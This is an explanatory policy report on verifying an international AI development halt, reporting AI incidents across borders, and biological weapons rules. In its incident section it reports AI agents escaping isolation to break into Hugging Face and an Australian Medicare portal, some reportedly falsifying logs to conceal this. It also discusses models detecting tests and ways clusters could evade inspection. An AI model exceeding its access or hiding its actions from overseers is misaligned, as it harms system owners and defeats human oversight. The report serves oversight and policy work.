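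The legal basis for such strikes is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model probably does not count as one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that have not consented to it.

The halt would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of proven success in safety research and a single development project that the whole world can monitor.

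### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of calculation that triggers a duty or a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that negotiators can set it as a total, in FLOP, or as a speed, in FLOP per second. The MIRI draft limits both the total for a training run and the speed of the chips that anyone may own without monitoring.

An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes that training uses 40% of that capacity.

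- One chip does 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- A thousand chips do 4 × 10^17.
- To reach 10^24 FLOP they need 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Reaching 10^25 would take the same chips about 290 days. The table gives the times for other clusters on the same assumptions.

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
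| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Somebody with 16 unmonitored chips would need five years to reach the banned level, and the chips would probably be obsolete by then. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach it in a working day, so monthly inspections would be useless and somebody would have to monitor the data centre continuously.

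The result depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 11.7 days, and that 16 would take two years. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use less precise arithmetic, which H100s do about twice as fast. Inspectors should probably plan for the shorter time, since a government that cheats will have engineers good enough to achieve it.

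### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Limits on compute are a stand-in for limits on what a model can do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of compute, which makes compute a less reliable stand-in.

The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^24 FLOP today. At that rate, in a little over four years it would take 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in 18 days. Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

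Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. But some of the most important improvements work differently in small training runs than in large ones, so the threefold trend may not hold for a 16-chip cluster. The four-year figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast, though it still indicates a risk.

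The main argument for restricting research is that if states limit only the chips, better methods will gradually undo the limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Developers can use computation after the main training run to get better results from a model. They can train the finished model further, which is why the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 for older models. They can also let the model work longer on each question, or have it try many answers and keep the best. Running a finished model in this way is called inference, and it does not count towards any training threshold. If two companies had identical models, both trained within the limit, the one with more chips for inference would get better results.

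The draft mostly tolerates this. In August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement quickly became outdated. By June 2026, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If models can do AI research, inspectors have to know what each model is being asked to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive.

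### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Without verification, American and Chinese officials would each assume that the other country was hiding chips.

Counting new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

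Chips already sold are harder to track. Governments can compare sales records with what owners declare, but this misses smuggled chips and consumer graphics cards. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer cards to break an agreement.

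Some methods already exist for checking where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections and walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. It also proposes a newer method, asking buyers at random to return chips at short notice. These checks can reveal that a chip is missing but cannot recover it. Chips that securely report on themselves would help more. Current chips do not do this well enough to withstand a determined government, and developing ones that do might take two to five years.

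**Inspecting data centres** works best on large sites. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat, and an inspector inside the building will immediately recognise it as a data centre. It is unclear whether outsiders would notice a site with 1,000 chips, and they probably would not notice one with fewer than 100. A government could also hide a large site inside a facility that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors would have to visit those as well.

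Ordinary inspections need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include destroying sample chips to examine them and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

The MIRI draft also weakens its surprise inspections by requiring the Executive Council to approve each one by consensus. The country must then open the suspected site within 24 hours. Read literally, the consensus rule lets the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, though no state has ever requested one.

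### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting the chips in a building does not show an inspector whether they are being used to train a banned model or to run existing models for customers, which is called inference. Inspectors could in principle tell the two apart, because training with current methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. They could therefore insist on slow cables between groups of chips, which would leave inference working but make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power use, or ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun a sample to see whether the results match.

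Another approach is to record the data going in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines how to do this at the network level, outside the AI chips. Neither government would then have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

All of these checks can miss a job that someone has disguised, and none of them covers chips that inspectors have not found. The draft also allows less intrusive monitoring at military and intelligence data centres because governments would otherwise refuse to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would presumably use one of those sites.

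This layer is also the least mature. Until the technology works, the draft requires either permanent on-site inspectors or chips that are verifiably switched off. I think this is the right default, but it would make an agreement signed soon much more expensive and intrusive than one signed after several years of engineering.

### Checking research, staff and secret projects

Research is harder to monitor than hardware because it can be done with so few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses this problem, which the MIRI draft left largely open. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the methods had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably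 find such small clusters.

His paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Some are familiar, such as search warrants and auditors who work full-time inside AI companies. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Other methods are new, such as having an AI system read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep trade secrets away from human inspectors. Somebody would still have to check that the AI reviewer was competent and that nobody had tricked it.

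**Interviewing staff** requires no new technology, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to do it. The people who can advance frontier AI probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, which makes interviews more practical. Interviews can expose a project that many people know about, especially if the agreement also protects staff who report violations, but they are much less likely to expose a small, loyal team. Lie detectors will not solve this problem because research has not established that they are reliable for screening.

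**Intelligence gathering** is one of the few ways to look for a secret government project. Agencies can intercept communications, trace payments for chips and recruit sources, and they would do so with or without a treaty. Arms control agreements since the 1970s have forbidden each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. But an AI project leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme, and an agency that finds evidence may not want to reveal how it got it.

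Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and intelligence are the best available answers. To limit the damage, he also proposes that inspectors review the code for every big training run and look for methods they do not recognise. A hidden team might invent a much better training method on a few dozen chips, but it would need thousands to get the full benefit, and most large clusters are monitored. The inspections would stop the team from using its method on those clusters, but not in a large secret data centre of its own.

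These limits become harder to enforce and check as AI systems take over more research. A ban on research by humans works partly because researchers fear prison and losing funding. Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. AI systems do not fear prison and are easy to copy. A secret project would then need chips but very few people, so interviews and whistleblowers would be much less useful for detecting it.

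### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Most proposals for checking AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its safeguards cover more than 700 declared facilities. The agency uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. It also analyses satellite images and takes environmental samples.

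AI resembles nuclear technology in that both depend on a scarce input from a small number of suppliers and both have civilian uses that states want to keep. The IAEA's record also shows that governments will accept cameras and foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings for decades.

However, nuclear material is easier to police than computation:

- The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Physics keeps that number fairly stable, whereas the computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling threefold a year.
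- Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later. A chip that has finished a banned training run looks like any other chip.
- A country that steals plutonium still has to build a weapon. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it immediately, given enough chips.

The politics of an AI halt would also differ from those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to put all their nuclear sites under safeguards. An AI halt would require the closest inspections in the United States and China. A better precedent for this is START I, the 1991 treaty under which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites. They made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

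Nuclear history also shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. The IAEA caught North Korea hiding plutonium in the early 1990s, partly thanks to intelligence from member states. North Korea refused the inspection the agency demanded, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed did not make it disarm. Supporters of an AI halt believe that a single failure of this kind could be fatal, so they need a more reliable system than the nuclear one they are using as a model.

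### Halt now, slow down, wait for a trigger, or set no limit

People who want **a halt now** argue mainly from uncertainty. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, so the only way to be sure of stopping in time is to stop early. Stopping late is also harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it. It gets harder still as chips spread, methods improve and states possibly start building secret facilities. These are good reasons to act early even for people who think superintelligence is decades away, if they expect to want a halt eventually.

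Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the AI industry to slow down without stopping. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposes outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

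A slower pace has several advantages. Safety researchers could keep studying the most capable models, where some problems may first appear, and patients and businesses would still get better tools. Embedded evaluators could observe what happens during training, which pre-release tests do not show. Companies could also start slowing down without waiting for a treaty or a count of the world's chips.

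Coordination is difficult because competitors would have to agree on what "pace" means and how to measure it, and competition law may limit what they can agree. A company that stays out gains an advantage over those that take part. Amodei also runs a business that profits from continued development, which is a reason to want someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Some governments may prefer an agreement that limits AI development only once a model reaches a **capability threshold**, a measured level of ability that states have decided in advance is too dangerous. This ties the limits directly to the danger and imposes little burden if the danger never arrives. Such an agreement may also be easier to sign, because no government has to give up anything today. The Call for Control leans toward this approach by mentioning capability thresholds.

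But a test can detect an ability only after someone has trained a model that has it, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher notes that testers cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. States could set the trigger well below the dangerous level. They would also have to build the verification system before the trigger is reached, because finding the world's chips takes months at best. These two changes would make a trigger agreement much more like the MIRI draft.

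Finally, some people want **no limits** on development. A country that halts development would give up economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and could fall behind rivals that refuse to sign or that sign and cheat. A government that expects others to cheat would see joining as giving the lead in a powerful technology to its least scrupulous competitor. If better AI would lead to new medicines, delaying it would also mean more deaths. The Trump administration's rejection of any "globalist scheme" fits this position, though its own Accord accepts that companies need safety controls.

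MIRI concedes most of these drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and cites this as a reason for a joint halt. Opponents can use the same estimate to argue that any halt some developers evade is worse than none.

The case for the halt depends largely on how likely the first developer of superintelligence is to lose control of it, since a developer that loses control gains nothing by being first. If that risk is small, the halt would seem to give up a large advantage for little added safety. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that risk from any other technology. Those estimates are opinions about a system that doesn't exist yet, and the experts disagree widely.

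### From the danger to the treaty

Even someone who accepts that the danger is real does not have to accept this remedy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They broke it down into four claims, all of which have to be true:

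1. Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
2. A system built this way will not share the goal of human survival.
3. It will be able to overpower human oversight.
4. The first such failure will be final, so nobody gets a second attempt.

Together, these claims support the conclusion that building superintelligence would be a catastrophe. The case for signing a treaty also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that states must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

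The gap matters because a government could instead restrict its own developers first, or developers could switch to training techniques that produce safer systems. If the treaty authorises strikes on data centres, it could also turn a false alarm about a training run into a war between nuclear powers. Those deciding whether to sign should weigh that risk as well as the risk from AI.

The MIRI draft does more than the book to close this gap. It responds to several alternatives, including better defences, a shorter pause and using AI to solve the safety problem. Its objection to ordinary regulation is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligence safe. That is a fair reason not to license superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the treaty would hold, and Scher and colleagues admit it is hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work. Their case for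 acting soon is more convincing, since most obstacles to verification seem to grow each year.

They also suggest reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before very large training runs. Binding limits would come only afterwards. A government could take the early steps without believing any of the book's four claims, and would find out whether the checks work before relying on them for its security. Export controls offer another chance to practise these checks, because the United States already has a reason to find out where its chips have gone.

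## Reporting serious AI incidents across borders

MIRI's staged plan calls for secure channels between governments early on. Even governments that would never sign the rest of the plan now want these channels, because AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into other people's computers twice in mid-2026. The second time, the computers belonged to a foreign government.

### Two break-ins and what followed

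OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI then paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

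The second case took much longer to surface. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and an agency called Services Australia runs it. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws this timeline from them:

- 19 June: an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. It lacks the usual safeguards of public models.
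- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody notices that day.
- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.
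- About 19 September: the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in.

The Australian government had told the public about the break-in by 24 September, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The difference from the 19 June date is probably due to time zones, since early morning on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in California.

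News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The Australian government had the news for another nine days before it reached the prime minister's office.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited so it could understand more of the facts, but had since learned to give notice even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites,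 and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese went further and said that a law he plans to introduce in 2027 would require companies to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would be able to fine companies that fail to notify the government rapidly. The law has not changed yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date.

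Australia is an American ally, and nobody there seems to have suspected an American attack, but China might suspect one after a similar break-in. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such a break-in was not deliberate.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

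The first choice is what counts as an incident. A rule that covers only actual harm would have missed the Medicare case. California's frontier AI law, for example, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report. The Australian review uses the much broader phrase "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means actions an AI system's users did not intend, which could include an agent deleting the wrong spreadsheet.

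A broad definition therefore needs a severity threshold, and experts who spoke to VOA differ on where it would lie. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would be reportable under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

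Triolo's lower threshold would catch near misses, which warn of worse incidents while doing little harm themselves. But if one company has had to notify more than 100 organisations, a low threshold could overwhelm foreign ministries with reports. Governments could set two thresholds, a low one for reports to the national regulator and a higher one for alerts abroad. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that both countries' leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

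The rule must also specify who reports to whom, and by when. A government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it, so Triolo thinks the United States and China would each need a domestic reporting law first. The rule must also define when the reporting period begins. If it begins only when the company has finished investigating, the company can delay its report by prolonging the investigation.

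Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. These reports go to European regulators, and the code has no provision for sending them to the Australian government.

Finally, the rule has to protect sensitive details. It also has to provide for follow-up, because a first report sent within a day will be incomplete and partly wrong.

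### How the nuclear and health systems work

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By September states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to tell countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. The state must do this "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. It must then supply updates and answer questions, but it can mark information as confidential. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

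The convention applies only when a release could have "radiological safety significance" for another state, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge this. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so a state could have stayed silent without clearly breaking the rule.

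The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, leave less to judgement. Annex 2 contains a decision procedure. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires a report to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
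3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yeses mean the country must notify WHO. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it.

States wrote this procedure in 2005 because of SARS. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China didn't report it to WHO until the following February. The rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The new rules also let WHO act on unofficial information, as it did with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

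The Annex 2 questions look like the better model for AI because other governments can answer them too and challenge a state that reached a different result. That is much harder with a phrase like "safety significance". Neither system punishes late reports, and both have worked best when someone outside the country had already noticed the problem.

### The US–China channel

Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using SI to mean super intelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was nearly identical but said "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the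 next exchange by November.

Neither phrase indicates how serious an incident has to be. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reports that a few days earlier the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had described the American proposal as covering incidents at the level of national security. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start operating. The texts also did not specify who would answer at each end.

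Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the published results are thin:

- China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.
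- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Xi's own words, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), were more general: AI should always remain under human control.
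- On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin.

The White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The commitment to the channel itself may have weakened. The September texts referred to establishing it, whereas The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remain unclear.

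A modest result was predictable. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. An existing channel can also fail, as it did in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An incident channel probably needs technical staff who talk routinely, so that its use does not depend on the state of political relations.

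### The Medicare case under a sample procedure

Suppose that governments adopted the following procedure. It borrows from the nuclear and health systems, and the deadlines are only illustrative.

1. Developers review what their agents did on outside networks within seven days of each run.
2. A developer that has reason to believe its agent entered a system without permission tells its home regulator within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know how.
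3. The regulator has 48 hours to answer four questions. Could the incident cause serious harm? Was the behaviour unexpected? Did it affect another country? Could that country mistake it for a deliberate attack? Two yeses require an alert.
4. The home government alerts a contact point in the affected country within 24 hours. Staff there are on duty day and night.
5. The developer sends a fuller report within a week and answers questions after that.

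For the Medicare break-in, the answer to at least two of the procedure's questions is yes, because the behaviour was unexpected and the portal was in another country. It is doubtful that the break-in caused harm, but the procedure doesn't require harm.

| Step | Latest date if every step works | Latest date if OpenAI still notices only on 12 August | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the break-in | 26 June | 12 August | By 12 August |
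| Developer reports it | 27 June | 13 August | 10 September, by email to Services Australia |
| Regulator decides to alert Australia | 29 June | 15 August | No rule required a decision |
| Australia's contact point knows | 30 June | 16 August | About 19 September for the central cyber security officials |

The developer's 24-hour deadline would have forced an earlier report. Even with OpenAI's slow detection, Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days before the email. Kwon's reason for waiting would not have excused the delay, because the duty to report starts with a reasonable belief.

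Faster detection could have saved another 47 days, but it is harder to guarantee. The week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records for incidents. Checking each run as it finishes might cost less, but it would still depend on accurate logs, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly falsified theirs.

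The choice of contact point matters because a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. OpenAI's email to a public inbox could also have failed to reach the right people, though the stakes were much lower.

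Australia's planned law could shorten the reporting chain by requiring companies to report directly to the Australian government. Australia would then not have to wait for the United States to pass a reporting law. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a mandatory scheme, but the law would be harder to enforce against a foreign company with little business in Australia. China and the United States would also probably not want their AI companies to report directly to each other's governments.

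### Hidden incidents and exposed weaknesses

The history of nuclear accidents and epidemics supports the objection that states will hide incidents. AI incidents may be even easier to hide, because radioactive dust drifts across borders and patients turn up in foreign hospitals, but the victim of a break-in may not notice anything, as Kwon conceded about Medicare.

A government often has a selfish reason to report an accident. If an American AI agent accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, the US government would want to tell China before Chinese investigators found the agent, since they might conclude it was an attack. This incentive applies to accidents that the other country might discover, but not to deliberate attacks, which no government will report. A government could also report a real attack as a malfunction, so the receiving country would need logs or other evidence to check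 the claim.

The same incentive is weaker when an incident is unlikely to be discovered. For those cases, the rule also needs protection for whistleblowers, a way for victims to report, and an international body that, like WHO, can make inquiries based on unofficial information. The Paris Call includes an early-warning pledge, but it is voluntary, and neither the United States nor China signed at launch.

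The other objection is that reports reveal weaknesses. A description of the break-in could help criminals attack the same system, and it could tell a rival government how capable the developer's unreleased model is. Splitting the report would remove most of the danger from criminals. The alert to the government would give the time, the system affected and whether the intrusion was continuing. Only the system's owner would get the technical details, so it could repair the flaw before anyone published them.

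Splitting the report offers less protection against rival governments, because the alert alone would reveal that an agent can enter a well-defended Chinese network. Washington might decide that keeping this capability secret matters more than Beijing's trust. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This may be the main reason to expect both governments to set a high threshold for reporting at first.

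Reporting can also bring punishment. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Companies that report AI incidents could face prosecution in Australia, where the review suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Developers that fear prosecution have a reason to investigate slowly and keep few written records.

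In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could likewise treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency and reserve its heaviest fines for concealment, though this would not settle who pays for harm abroad. The leniency would have to exclude recklessness. Otherwise, a developer could run unsafe tests and protect itself by reporting each failure on time.

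## Rules for biotechnology

Governments outlawed biological weapons half a century ago but never created a body to check compliance. Laboratories, research funders and companies that make DNA to order do much of the everyday work of keeping dangerous pathogens from people who would misuse them. That work gets harder if AI lets more people attempt such misuse.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025). Parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

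Whether a germ is legal under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) depends on its intended use, not on a list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but keeping the same culture for a weapon is illegal. A stock far larger than the vaccine work needs would also be hard to justify. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this "general purpose criterion" covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. A new virus designed with AI would therefore be illegal as a weapon without any change to the treaty.

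A ban based on purpose is hard to check. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, so an inspector has to judge what the owner intends. Counting material, as nuclear inspectors do, helps little because microbes multiply.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Parties have agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never send one. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its allies may hold a veto. Russia did this in 2022, alleging that the United States ran military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

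Negotiators spent years on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have declared relevant sites, and a new organisation would have visited them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks stopped because they needed consensus.

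The American argument about cheating held inspections to a high standard. Even if inspectors could not prove that a country was complying, they might still have made cheating riskier, and other governments would at least have had the right to ask for a visit.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged the other parties to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Kremlin welcomed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft.

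Very little followed. The United States submitted no working paper when the parties met in Geneva that December. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno and officials from three other departments held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that DiNanno suggested AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it to AI. The officials sidestepped questions about how anyone would make sure such a system worked. On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting.

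AI could help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, for example by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific publications. But as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out, AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to. Without one, inspectors would have no right to investigate on site even if software found a suspicious pattern.

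### The working group's last week

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it. The group's tenth and final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. As of early December, the group had not adopted a report. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and has to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which will decide what to do with the group's report.

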